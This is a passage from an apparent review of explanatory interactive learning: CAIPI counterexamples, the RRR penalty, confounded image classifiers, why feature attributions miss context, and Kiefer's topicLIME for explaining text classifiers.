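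A simplified version for the two-feature classifier penalises the derivative of the score with respect to feature 2, which is $w_2$. Training then minimises $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \lambda_1 w_2^2$. With $\lambda_1 = 8$, the weights for the example $(1, 1)$ become $(0.9, 0.1)$. The irrelevant feature therefore keeps a small weight, whereas the counterexample reduced it to 0. But the penalty works better when irrelevant features occur together. In the three-feature example, it reduces both of their weights from 0.33 to 0.09, while the one-at-a-time counterexamples left them unchanged.

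On the clothing images, the penalty gave a test accuracy of 85.3 per cent, about the same as with three to five counterexamples per image, without adding any pictures. Its main restriction is that it needs a model with derivatives, which rules out decision trees, for example. Derivatives also describe only very small changes. A network could be insensitive to slight changes in the shade of a patch and still respond when the patch turns from black to white.

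### Diseased leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to plant research in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They wanted a neural network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*, using photographs of small discs cut from the leaves. They also had hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than the red, green and blue of a photograph. The network did very well, but its explanations highlighted the agar under the discs instead of the leaf tissue.

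The researchers describe the correction, that the background should not count, as coming from a plant scientist who works with the model. They applied the penalty to the network's last convolutional layer, which represents larger regions of the image, instead of to single pixels.

On the ordinary test images, the correction made the results slightly worse. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell from 99 to 95 per cent for the hyperspectral images and from 89 to 87 per cent for the photographs, where the network continued to use the background to some extent. These test images had the same confounder as the training images, so ignoring it meant losing a useful clue. The researchers then replaced the background of the hyperspectral test images with a uniform average colour. When they averaged the colour over the whole image, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better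 than guessing, and the corrected network's was 82 per cent. When they averaged it over the background only, the uncorrected network scored 81 per cent and the corrected one 87 per cent.

A similar drop in accuracy occurred with ordinary photographs, where many pictures of horses had a source tag in the lower left corner. Corrections from a simulated user stopped the network from relying on the tag, but its test accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. Anyone who judges corrections by accuracy on data with the same confounder will tend to conclude that they make the model worse.

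The plant study also shows that destructive corrections have an advantage when it is unclear what a valid explanation would be. About half of the infected samples had no visible spots, and Schramowski and colleagues note that even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation would look like early in the disease. The expert can still confidently rule out agar as a symptom. Slany cites a 2022 study by Hagos, Curran and Namee that found feedback on misleading features worked better than feedback on relevant ones.

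### Counterexamples that make things worse

A correct counterexample does not always improve the classifier. Slany investigated why for random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. According to the thesis, counterexamples never make a tree less likely to use the relevant features, but they may fail to reduce the forest's error. An upper bound on that error is

$$\frac{\bar{\rho}\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2},$$

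where $s$ is the average strength of the trees, meaning how reliably they give the right answer, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between them. A forest does well if its trees are accurate and make different mistakes. Counterexamples repeat the same relevant values, so they don't make the trees more varied. They make the trees stronger only if the original example resembles the rest of the data. Five copies of a highly unusual patient, for instance, mostly teach the forest about patients it will rarely see.

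The proof assumes that irrelevant features are unrelated to the label. Slany acknowledges that confounders violate this assumption, so the result does not strictly cover the main situation in which people use counterexamples.

Slany's remedy is a filter that calculates the distances between the corrected example and all the others. If the median distance is above a threshold, the system adds no counterexamples. Otherwise it adds five. Slany tested the filter on four data sets, about credit, income, diabetes and heart disease, with labels generated by known formulas so that a program could replace the person. Without the filter, adding more counterexamples did not reliably improve the results. On the credit data, the forest wrongly classified 7.2 per cent of negative cases as positive with no counterexamples, 9.1 per cent with one, 9.5 per cent with three and 8.4 per cent with five. With the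 filter, the share was 6.7 per cent.

Across the four data sets and four quality measures, the filter did better than five unfiltered counterexamples in ten comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. This is only weak support for the filter, because Slany searched for the threshold that gave the best results, each figure is the best value reached during a run, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On the income data, the error rates with the filter were identical to those without any counterexamples, so the filter apparently rejected nearly all of them.

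### Generating more plausible counterexamples

Some counterexamples have the wrong label. Slany describes a program that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. The person marks the horizontal bar as the relevant part of a seven, and the system produces counterexamples by moving, resizing and rotating that bar. If the bar is rotated far enough, it looks like a one, but the counterexample is still labelled "seven".

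To avoid this, Slany used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and can then generate new ones like them. In a test with simulated feedback, accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent however many counterexamples the system added, but the explanations changed more. Without counterexamples, the classifier had the right reasons for 78 per cent of the ones but only 0.3 per cent of the sevens. It had in effect learned to recognise a one and to answer "seven" otherwise. With five counterexamples per correction, it had the right reasons for 59 per cent of the ones and 8 per cent of the sevens. Slany counts this better balance as an improvement, although the classifier's reasons were still wrong for more than 90 per cent of the sevens.

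For data in tables, Slany had gpt-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old, write the counterexamples. Slany added a misleading column that copied the label in about nine out of ten rows, and a valid counterexample had to have the opposite value in that column. At most 13 per cent of the generated rows were valid. A second program checked each row against logical rules and revised the language model's instructions after every violation. This raised the share of valid rows to 91 per cent on the credit data but only 3 per cent on the breast cancer data. The classifier was seldom right for the wrong reasons on the cancer data, so there were few opportunities to revise the instructions.

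The low initial figures do not show that language models are bad at this task. Slany deliberately told the model to choose from eleven values, only one of them valid, so a random choice would have been right 9 per cent of the time. More usefully, the results show that valid counterexamples helped. On the credit data, the share of correct predictions with correct explanations was 35 per cent without counterexamples, 37 per cent with unchecked ones and 46 per cent with checked ones. The classifier's precision hardly changed.

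Nearly all of these results come from simulated feedback. The thesis also includes an experiment in which human annotations, entered through a graphical interface, guided the classifier. The task was so easy that corrected labels alone matched ordinary training, which left little for corrected explanations to improve. The runs were not repeated because the labelling took too much effort.

### Corrections that do not last

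The clothing experiment avoided catastrophic feedback forgetting because every image was corrected. Such forgetting is a risk when a few corrections are added to a large data set. In Slany's example, a program correctly predicts a high risk of diabetes for Marie, who has a high body mass index, but the explanation shows that it would have predicted a low risk for a man with the same index. A physician rejects sex as a reason, and the system adds five counterexamples. In the next round, the program makes the same mistake about another woman, Sandra.

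Adding more copies is risky, because with enough of them the classifier would learn mainly from the counterexamples and lose what it learned from the original data. Slany's alternative is to store the corrections outside the classifier. A rule-learning program turns them into rules such as "a high body mass index means a high risk". When a new patient is similar enough to one whose explanation the physician has corrected, the rule makes the prediction instead of the classifier.

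In a test with simulated corrections on diabetes data, the rules always had the right reasons, but this was guaranteed because they could contain only relevant features. The classifier had the right reasons for 47 per cent of its correct predictions in the first 50 rounds and 78 per cent later. The combined system performed much like CAIPI overall, even though the rules were deciding about a quarter of the cases by the end. If the physician makes a mistake, storing the correction as a rule preserves the mistake and applies it to similar patients, a risk that this test could not reveal.

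### Classifying gender from photographs

Satriani and colleagues compared counterexamples, the RRR penalty and a combination of the two on a task where classifiers often rely on stereotypes. They selected 1,830 photographs of single people from a public collection, half labelled male and half female, and trained a neural network to predict the label. Each photograph came with an exact outline of the person, and a simulated user treated only the area inside it as relevant.

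In each round, the system took five photographs. They were either ones about which the network was uncertain or ones that it had classified correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence. For CAIPI, the researchers altered the colours and contrast of the background in one, three or five copies of each photograph. They measured how well the highlighted region overlapped with the person, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what share of the explanation's total weight fell on the background. A selection of the 22 settings shows how widely the results varied:

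| Method | Photographs corrected | Copies | Overlap with person | Weight on background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | – | – | 0.316 | 74% | 74.6% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 1 | 0.343 | 70% | 75.4% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 5 | 0.229 | 82% | 71.2% |
| CAIPI | Confident | 5 | 0.502 | 58% | 66.1% |
| RRR penalty | Confident | – | 0.356 | 64% | 72.4% |
| Both | Confident | 1 | 0.463 | 54% | 74.9% |

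Most settings directed the network's attention towards the person, but 20 of the 22 reduced its accuracy. The setting with the best overlap had one of the largest losses of accuracy. With five copies and photographs the network was uncertain about, CAIPI made it rely more on the background. Photographs the network classified confidently generally worked better, although ordinary active learning selects those it is uncertain about. They probably worked better because a counterexample can expose a confident prediction that is based on the background.

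The small gain in accuracy with CAIPI, from 74.6 to 75.4 per cent, is weak evidence that it improves the model. Satriani and colleagues report 1,198 photographs for training and 257 each for validation and testing, which leaves 118 unaccounted for. The accuracies without corrections and with CAIPI all match a whole number of correctly classified photographs out of 118, but none do out of 257. If the test set had 118 photographs, the model classified only one more correctly with CAIPI than without corrections.

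The evidence for greater fairness is also doubtful. Without corrections, women made up 53.8 per cent of the misclassified people. With CAIPI, using confident photographs and five copies, their share fell to 52.0 per cent, which the researchers present as an improvement. But the network made more mistakes with both women and men. Misclassified women rose from about 14 to 18 per cent of all test photographs, and misclassified men from about 12 to 16 per cent.

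The outlines include people's clothes, so a network that identifies women by their dresses would get a perfect score for relying on the person. Satriani and colleagues expected clothing bias and include it among the stereotypes they want corrections to address. But a correction that only separates relevant regions from irrelevant ones cannot address this bias, because the network already uses the relevant region, but in the wrong way.

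## What missing context means

A network that recognises women by their dresses uses the right part of the photograph, so an explanation that only marks this part gives a person no reason to object. Kiefer and colleagues see a similar gap in explanations of text. They write that people and learning systems interact mostly "via mutual explanations that miss contextual information". In their example, LIME's list for the Bank Board report gives "short" and "term" separate weights, so the reader cannot tell whether the classifier connects them.

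### Three charges against CAIPI

The complaint is about such exchanges in general, but Kiefer and colleagues bring three charges against CAIPI in particular:

- CAIPI only deletes, which means that it accepts only destructive corrections. Even these may be rare, because active learning may seldom select a correct prediction with the wrong reasons, the only case in which CAIPI asks for them.
- CAIPI treats features as independent. It starts from explanations that weigh each word separately, and it removes rejected words separately too. This leaves little room for what an expert knows about how the words are related.
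- A feature is either in or out. An expert who thinks that "bank" should count, but less than it does now, has no way to express this.

The criticisms about deletion and all-or-nothing feedback concern which replies the person can give. They apply to CAIPI as Teso and Kersting ran it, but not to explanatory interactive learning in general.

Only the criticism about independence concerns context, and it combines two problems. First, the person sees words without the links between them and may misjudge those words. Second, if the person rejects "term", CAIPI produces a report about "short discount notes", and Kiefer and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on such unrealistic texts may generalise badly. That could happen even if the person was right to reject "term", so it is not evidence that missing context makes people's feedback worse.

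### A test for missing context

Kiefer and colleagues describe context loosely, as a word's semantic links. Under a more exact test, information is missing context if the explanation leaves it out and knowing it would change which correction is right.

In symbols, let a situation $s$ consist of a model, a case and the purpose of the explanation. Write $E(s)$ for the explanation and $c(s)$ for the right correction, which may be to change nothing. The explanation lacks context if there is another possible situation $s'$ for which

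$$E(s) = E(s') \quad \text{but} \quad c(s) \neq c(s').$$

The missing context is whatever distinguishes the two situations. The list for the Bank Board report also omits the announcement's date, but the date is not missing context because knowing it would not change any correction.

Four kinds of information can pass this test. One is how the parts of the input work together. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define such interactions as "the contextual dependence between features that jointly impact predictions". The list looks the same whether the classifier counts "term" towards "interest" only when "short" is also present or wherever "term" occurs. The first behaviour is sensible, but the second needs correcting because it also counts "term" in a report about a minister's term of office.

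Another kind of missing context is how the model behaves on other inputs. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network that learned to read coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images but not in the test images, and the network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 23 per cent. It classified one zero as a nine, though the explanation correctly highlighted the zero itself. Only someone who knows that all the nines in the training images had this zero's colour would see the fault and correct the network's use of colour. Anyone else might conclude that the network had trouble with the shape. *Human-Centered Explanations* (Finzel, 2024) cites several critical reviews which conclude that local explanations alone are not enough to judge whether a model is reliable.

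The missing information can also be a fact about the case that the model did not observe. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h because debris covers its camera. At 50 km/h, the car hits a bump it could not observe, veers off the road and crashes into a wall. A complete account of the software's reasoning would include the sign but not the bump. An engineer who does not know about the bump might try to correct the steering, which was not at fault.

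Finally, a person may not know which question the explanation answers. Suppose that "rate" adds 0.15 to the probability of "interest" and 0.12 to that of "foreign exchange", while "discount" adds 0.04 to the first and nothing to the second. "Rate" is the main answer to "Why interest?". But the answer to "Why interest rather than foreign exchange?" is the difference between the two contributions, 0.03 for "rate" and 0.04 for "discount". *Shapley in Context* (2026) gives this subtraction as a general rule for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of adding them. An editor who wants the program to stop confusing the two subjects would be satisfied with "rate" after seeing the contributions to "interest", but not after seeing the differences.

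People may also read attribution scores as causal effects. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen set of reference inputs. These associations can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that seldom hold.

### Two models with the same explanation

An invented pair of models proves that one list of weights can fit two different ways of combining words. Both models look only for "discount" and "rate". One answers yes (1) only if both words appear, and the other answers yes if either appears. A linear model fitted to the four possible combinations, all with equal weight, gives these results:

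| Words present | "Both" model | Linear fit | "Either" model | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "discount" and "rate" | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| "discount" only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "rate" only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each word is present in half of the combinations, independently of the other word, so its weight in the linear fit is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For the "both" model this is $\tfrac{1}{2} - 0 = 0.5$, and for the "either" model it is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$. For a report that contains both words, the two models therefore give the same answer and the same explanation, with a weight of 0.5 for "discount" and 0.5 for "rate".

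But they need different corrections. The "either" model needs correcting if a report belongs under "interest" only when both words appear, and the "both" model needs correcting if one word is enough. The person cannot tell which model is in use from the list or from the fidelity score, because every estimate in the table is off by 0.25 and $R^2$ is about 0.67 for both models. Only the constant differs (−0.25 and 0.25), and lists of weighted words normally leave it out.

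LIME counts copies more heavily the more they resemble the original, so these two models no longer produce the same word weights. If each missing word halves how much a copy counts, each word's weight is 0.67 in the "both" model and 0.33 in the "either" model. But a slightly different "both" model, which outputs 1 when both words appear and 0.5 otherwise, also gives each word a weight of 0.33, so the person again sees one list that fits two models.

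Shapley values have the same problem because they are averages. With two words, the Shapley value of "rate" is the average of what "rate" adds when it is alone and what it adds when "discount" is already there. These two effects are 0 and 1 in the "both" model, and 1 and 0 in the "either" model. The average is 0.5 in each case, so averaging removes the information that the person needs.

Two opposite inputs to a single model can also have the same explanation. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) examines a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on. The paper reports that Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, gives identical numbers for an input with both features on and one with both off. A score for the pair of features distinguishes the two inputs.

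However, a pair's score does not always show how a feature acts. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) compares an "either" model when both features are on with a "both" model when only one is on. In the first case, each feature makes the other unnecessary. In the second, the absence of one feature stops the other from having an effect. If each feature is on in half of the reference data, the pair's score is −0.25 in both cases. Oh therefore measures what a feature does alone, what it does alongside the rest of the input, and what the rest does without it. In tests with known answers, this method correctly identified about three quarters of the cases of each type, while the pair score and the feature's own score together could not distinguish the types at all.

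The study by Oh also checked how often this ambiguity occurs in models trained on real data about insurance charges, wine, house prices and bicycle hire. It compared pairs of features whose SHAP values (a common form of Shapley values) had the same sign and differed by at most 10 per cent. Between 45 and 57 per cent of these pairs acted in different ways, for example one on its own and the other only in combination. The ambiguity is therefore common, at least among features with a clear effect. Oh left out about three quarters of the features because they had no relevant effect or an uncertain classification. The study used tabular data and did not test whether people would have corrected the features differently.

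In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on neural networks that had learned artificial tasks built from "and", "or" and "exactly one" rules. They added irrelevant inputs and counted how often a method scored a necessary input below an irrelevant one. Even for networks with perfect accuracy, this happened in about 26 per cent of cases with the best method and 53 per cent with the worst.

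Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that attribution often works reasonably well in practice because text and images mostly involve "and" and "or" rules, while "exactly one" rules are rare. That is plausible if the aim is to find the relevant features. But someone correcting a model also needs to know how it combines those features, and equal word weights don't show whether the rule is "and" or "or".

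The problem is more serious for some models than for others. In a linear classifier, each word adds the same amount to the score whatever the other words are, so the explanation has no interactions to omit. Kiefer and colleagues mainly used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, partly because trees readily learn interactions. That choice makes sense for studying context, but their complaint applies less to simpler text classifiers.

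### What highlighting cannot show

Before Kiefer and colleagues published their complaint, Schmid and Finzel had pointed out that highlighting parts of an image cannot show a relation, the absence of something, or the value of a feature.

Relations between parts are the clearest example of missing context. Highlighting a tumour and the fat beside it does not show whether the classifier requires them to touch. Finzel adds that two classes may contain the same parts and differ only in their spatial arrangement or, in a video, their order of appearance. The same problem arises in text, where Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, object that the usual attribution methods treat single words as the basic units and miss meaning that spans several words.

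Absence is difficult to show in an image because there is nothing to highlight. Finzel notes that an image has the same number of pixels whether or not it shows a given object. A second colour can mark regions that count against a class, but its meaning depends on the competing classes and on whether the prediction was correct.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained language models to separate ten-word sentences containing the name "John" from sentences in which a random word replaced it. The models could do this perfectly. For the first class, the explanations singled out "John". For the second, the only real reason was that "John" was missing, but the explanation method could score only words that were present. It spread its scores over the sentence, with somewhat higher ones near the beginning, the end and the replaced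 word. These scores also varied more than those for the first class between models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. A person who struck the highest-scoring words from such an explanation would be correcting reasons the model did not use.

The value of a feature matters when the model relies on the wrong property of the right object. In an example from Stammer and colleagues, an image belongs to a class if it shows a large cube and a large cylinder, but all the large cubes in the training images are grey. The explanation highlights the cube. The person should object to its colour but can only accept or reject the cube, and rejecting it would remove a valid reason. Stammer and colleagues compare such explanations to a child who points at something but can't say why it matters. Teso and colleagues draw on this work to argue that explanations at the level of the raw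 input may not be enough to remove wrong reasons.

This limit affects images more than other data. In a table, an explanation can print the value next to the feature, for example "body mass index: 35". In a list of words, the word itself is usually the value.

People can also take in highlighting at a glance, unlike more detailed explanations. Finzel suggests that it may be enough for experts checking whether a classifier has found a structure they already know, but that novices, and experts with unclear cases, need more detail. An explanation that is adequate for one person can therefore lack context for another.

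### From missing context to bad corrections

The complaint implies an argument in five steps:

1. The explanations in most mutual exchanges omit context.
2. Which correction is right depends on that context.
3. The person cannot supply the context unaided.
4. The person's corrections suffer as a result.
5. Showing the context repairs them.

The two-word example shows that the first two steps can both hold at once, and Oh's results suggest that they often do for models trained on tables, but neither shows how people respond.

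One objection to the third step is that the person can read the document. CAIPI shows the whole example along with the explanation, so anyone who finds "term" in the list can check the document and see that it follows "short". Missing links between words would then be a minor inconvenience.

But the document shows only how the words are related in the text, and the person needs to know how the model used them. Someone reading the Bank Board report can see that "short" and "term" belong together, but not whether the classifier would respond to "term" without "short". Likewise, someone reading a report that contains both "discount" and "rate" cannot tell whether the "both" model or the "either" model classified it.

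*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes understanding the task (knowing which reports belong under "interest") from understanding the model (knowing which reports the classifier would put there). The paper argues that, without assumptions about people's intuitions, an explanation can improve only their understanding of the model, not of the task or the model's errors. To correct a model, a person has to compare their understanding of the task with their understanding of the model. An editor brings knowledge of the task and can improve it by reading the report more carefully, but has to get knowledge of the model from the model itself.

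The reply is strong for interactions between words and for behaviour on other inputs, since both are facts about the model. It is weak for facts that were never in the model's data, because the person may know them better than anyone. For example, an engineer who has inspected the road can point out the bump without help. People usually know what they want to ask of an explanation, but they may need a label to know which question they can answer with the numbers.

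People can also get some of the context by experimenting, if the system allows it. Deleting "rate" from the report and running the classifier again distinguishes the two models, because the output falls to 0 in the "both" model and stays at 1 in the "either" model. To prevent misunderstanding, Jacovi and colleagues recommend either this kind of interactive comparison or a more complete explanation. Experimenting quickly becomes laborious, however, because the 15 words that Kiefer and colleagues allowed LIME for each Reuters report form 105 pairs.

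The fourth step need not follow from the first three, because someone who lacks context may guess correctly or leave the explanation alone. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people tend to fill the gaps in an explanation with assumptions, often by imagining how they themselves would have acted. Such a reader may approve of "term" when it needs correcting. Conversely, a reader who wrongly believes that "discount" alone is enough for the classifier might strike the word and damage a model that was right. Jacovi and colleagues base their argument on psychological research into how people explain behaviour, not on measurements of corrections, so it gives a reason to expect bad corrections but does not show how common they are.

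Even if missing context does cause bad corrections, showing it may not repair them, because the person must also be able to express what they have learned. Suppose both words should be necessary, and the system shows the person that it is using the "either" model. Under CAIPI, the person can strike "discount", "rate", both or neither. If they strike "rate", CAIPI adds a copy of the report without "rate" and keeps the label "interest". This copy trains the classifier to treat "discount" as enough, which is the mistake the person wanted to correct. To learn that both words are necessary, the classifier needs a report with only one of them and a different label, which CAIPI never produces. The criticism that CAIPI only deletes is therefore relevant to context after all, because better explanations are of little use if people can reply only by deleting.

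More context also takes more attention. Kiefer and colleagues limited the length of their explanations because people can hold only about five to nine items in mind. Their limit for Reuters reports, 15 words, is still well above that. A list of all 105 pairs of those words would be complete in one respect but almost useless to a person.

To test the last step, an experiment would have to add context to the explanation and keep everything else the same. Kiefer and colleagues' alternative to CAIPI changes the explanations, the replies a person can give and the way the system builds counterexamples, so any of these changes could explain a better result.

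## Explaining by groups of related words

Explaining a prediction by groups of related words is one way to restore the links between words. *CaSE* (Kiefer, 2022) does this with topicLIME, a version of LIME that removes a whole group at a time and reports one weight per group. TopicLIME changes the explanation but not the replies a person can give, so testing it comes closer to isolating the effect of context than testing the complete alternative to CAIPI.

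### How a topic model finds the groups

The groups come from a topic model, a program that looks for words that tend to occur in the same texts. Kiefer used a common type, latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats every text as the product of a simple random process. Each text has its own mixture of topics, and each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. To produce a word, the process draws a topic from the text's mixture and then draws a word from that topic. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is therefore

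$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_{k} P(w \mid k)\,P(k \mid d),$$

where $k$ runs over the topics. Training works backwards from real texts to topics and mixtures that could plausibly have produced them. Nobody tells the program what the topics should be about.

The developer has to choose the number of topics. Kiefer trained models with different numbers of topics and kept the one with the highest coherence, a score for how strongly a topic's most probable words tend to occur near each other. Earlier research had found that this score agreed best with people's ratings of topics. The selected model had 19 topics for a collection of 9,100 Reuters reports on 52 subjects.

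For AG News, a collection of short news items, the same procedure gave 13 topics. One has "police", "killed", "attack" and "bomb" among its most probable words and is easy to understand. Another has "game", "India", "Australia", "fan", "video" and "cricket", and seems to mix sport with video games. In this collection, "gold" is grouped with "world", "cup", "win" and "champion", presumably because of medals. Topics depend on the texts they come from, so the same word can be grouped with different words in another collection.

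### Removing a whole topic

To explain one prediction, topicLIME goes through these steps:

1. Assign each word of the report to the topic in which it is most probable, and put words the topic model does not know into a leftover group.
2. Give each topic in the report one switch.
3. Continue as LIME does, but delete all of a topic's words when its switch is off, and report one weight per topic along with the topic's words.

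Kiefer took the idea from LIME's treatment of images. LIME divides an image into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours and hides whole patches rather than single pixels, because one pixel means little on its own. In topicLIME, words correspond to pixels and topics to patches.

Kiefer acknowledges in the 2023 thesis that topics differ from image patches in one way. A program finds the patches in the image it is explaining, but it finds the topics in the whole collection and then applies them to the report. Step 1 uses only $P(w \mid k)$, which is the same for every report, so "term" goes into the same group whether it appears in "short term notes" or means a minister's term of office. Another version of step 1 allows a word to belong to several topics, but these are also the same for every report. The context that topicLIME adds describes how words are used across the collection,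 and it may not fit the report being explained.

### The sale of a gold mining company

One of Kiefer's examples is a Reuters report about a company called CRA, which has sold Forrest Gold, the owner of two mines in Western Australia, to a consortium. The right subject is "acquisition", but the classifier chose "gold". Both explanations account for the wrong answer:

| Explanation | Part of the report | Weight for "gold" |
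|---|---|---|
| LIME | gold | 0.384 |
| LIME | acquisition | −0.082 |
| LIME | year | 0.014 |
| LIME | unit, reuter, leading, will, whim, western | between −0.006 and 0.005 |
| topicLIME | "FED, Assets & Deposits": gold, consortium, unit, disclose, mining, mines, project | 0.383 |
| topicLIME | "Loan and tax": sold, acquisition | −0.086 |

The topic list is easier to take in because it leaves out fillers such as "will" and "reuter" and puts "sold" next to "acquisition". A reader can quickly see that the classifier gave some weight to evidence of a sale but more to evidence of mining.

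However, the first topic's weight is almost identical to the weight of "gold" alone. LIME gives the topic's other six words no positive weight, and "unit" counts slightly against the prediction. The word list therefore suggests that nearly all of the topic's contribution came from "gold", while the topic list gives the impression that all seven words contributed. Kiefer reads the topic list this way, concluding that the classifier drew its confidence from words like "gold", "mining" and "project".

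The difference matters when a person makes a correction, because rejecting the whole topic also rejects "consortium", which is a reasonable clue that the report is about a takeover.

Both explanations also miss the link between "Forrest" and "Gold", which is specific to this report. Three of the five occurrences of "gold" are part of the company's name, and two refer to the metal. LIME and topicLIME both delete all five together, so neither can show whether the name misled the classifier. A group consisting of "Forrest" and "Gold" would have been more useful here, but a topic model of the whole collection is unlikely to form one.

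### What the labels add

The topic numbers mean nothing to a reader, so the topics need names. Kiefer mentions programs that can name them, and also "eyeballing", in which a person looks at a topic's most probable words and thinks of a title. *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis* criticizes eyeballing, which its abstract calls "cursory and largely unsystematic".

Labels for groups of words can mislead readers. In the gold mine report, "gold" and "mining" appear under a label about the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), assets and deposits, perhaps because reports about central banks often mention gold reserves. The label makes little sense for the sale of a mine. A reader could conclude that the classifier had mistaken the report for banking news, though the word list contains no evidence of this.

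Kiefer and colleagues call topic 12, which includes "sold" and "acquisition", "Loan and tax" in one figure and "Merger & Acquisition" in another, which shows the gold mine report with the same two weights. A person who sees "Merger & Acquisition" will probably want the topic to count for more, while one who sees "Loan and tax" may dismiss it as irrelevant to the sale of a mine. The classifier is the same, so at least one of these corrections must be wrong.

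The explanation for the Bank Board report has a similar problem:

| Topic label | Words | Weight for "interest" |
|---|---|---|
| Financial rates | discount, rates, rate | 0.288 |
| FED, Assets & Deposits | federal, bank | 0.035 |
| Foreign exchange | short, term | 0.030 |
| Loan and tax | loan | 0.004 |

"Short" and "term" now appear together because the topic model grouped them, but the topic model uses no information about the classifier, so this may not answer the original complaint. Their joint weight of 0.030 is higher than their total of 0.017 in LIME's list. The classifier may be responding to the combination, but two separate runs of a random procedure could also differ by this much. The label "Foreign exchange" could also lead an editor to reject the two words, although they correctly describe the notes.

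One way to test a label is to check whether it lets someone predict what belongs to the group. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built this test into the training of a text classifier called ECO-Concept. The classifier learns 20 "concepts", each of which responds to certain passages. One language model describes a concept in words, and another uses the description to mark matching passages in new texts. If the marked passages differ from those the concept responds to, further training adjusts the concept. The label "FED, Assets & Deposits" would probably fail such a test, because few people would guess that the group includes "mines" and "disclose".

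### A closer fit to the classifier

Kiefer's main evidence for topicLIME is its fidelity, measured without human participants. The thesis gives $R^2$ and the approximation error (the average gap between the classifier's and the linear model's outputs on the original texts) for three collections of texts and three types of classifier. LIME's figure comes first:

| Texts | Classifier | Approximation error | $R^2$ |
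|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | XGBoost | 0.0195 → 0.0076 | 0.864 → 0.951 |
| Reuters | Logistic regression | 0.0545 → 0.0409 | 0.697 → 0.847 |
| Reuters | Support vector machine | 0.0371 → 0.0277 | 0.733 → 0.862 |
| Newsgroups | XGBoost | 0.0071 → 0.0032 | 0.755 → 0.798 |
| Newsgroups | Logistic regression | 0.0321 → 0.0169 | 0.692 → 0.738 |
| Newsgroups | Support vector machine | 0.0240 → 0.0156 | 0.733 → 0.765 |
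| AG News | XGBoost | 0.0394 → 0.0342 | 0.863 → 0.884 |
| AG News | Logistic regression | 0.0736 → 0.0678 | 0.732 → 0.761 |
| AG News | Support vector machine | 0.0634 → 0.0602 | 0.785 → 0.808 |

TopicLIME did better in all nine comparisons, though the gains on AG News were small. In a further test with XGBoost, Kiefer deleted the features that each explanation ranked highest. Deleting topicLIME's choices reduced the classifier's confidence by 11 to 21 per cent more than deleting LIME's did.

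The gain is consistent, but it does not show that readers learn more about how words work together. Of the two invented models from the previous section, one outputs 1 only if "discount" and "rate" both appear, and the other outputs 1 if either appears. If a topic model puts both words into one topic, every copy contains both words or neither, and both models output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The topic gets a weight of 1 for both models, and $R^2$ rises from 0.67 to 1. The explanation still can't distinguish the two models, because there are no longer any copies with only one of the words, which would have shown the difference.

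Kiefer also tested a hybrid that deletes words by topic but still reports a list of single words. Its approximation error was lower than topicLIME's on both collections tested. For XGBoost on Reuters, it was 0.0053, compared with 0.0076 for topicLIME and 0.0195 for LIME. The better fit therefore comes from how the copies are made, not from showing groups to the reader. However, the hybrid's word weights need careful interpretation. If each word belongs to one topic, the words of a topic always disappear together, so the data are not enough to determine how to divide the weight among them.

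For many classifiers, the topic list mostly regroups the information in the word list. Kiefer compared pairs of topics in 100 Reuters reports for each of five classifiers, checking whether the topic with the larger weight also had the larger sum of LIME word weights. The two rankings usually agreed when each word belonged to only one topic or a few. They differed most for classifiers built from decision trees, when the topics were broad. Kiefer attributes this to combinations of words that such classifiers learn, and tested the idea by deleting words from XGBoost's input. XGBoost lost more confidence when the deleted words were chosen by topicLIME rather than LIME, and its approximation error also fell by a larger percentage than the other classifiers' did. These results support the idea only indirectly, because they show that topicLIME found more influential words, but not that those words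 work in combination.

A newer method derives its groups from the classifier's behaviour. In *ProToMEx*, Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026) generate artificial inputs for a classifier that works on tables and record its answers. They treat each input's values, together with the classifier's answer, as the words of a "document", so each topic is a set of values that tend to go with a particular answer. For a refused loan, one topic might contain low income and high debt, and another an unstable employment history. In the invented example, such groups could in principle separate the two models, because every input that gets a yes from the "both" model contains both words, while two of the three combinations that get a yes from the "either" model contain only one. Georgara and colleagues found that their method's fidelity was comparable to LIME's and its speed 30 to 40 times higher, but neither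 measure shows whether people understand the groups.

### Two studies with readers

Kiefer's thesis includes two online studies with human participants, both run through the University of Bamberg. In the first, 27 people read ten Reuters reports, each shown with the subject the classifier had chosen. They then saw a LIME and a topicLIME explanation side by side, as bar charts with the same number of words, and picked the one that better helped them understand the prediction. Thirteen participants studied psychology, ten studied computing-related subjects, and four were not students.

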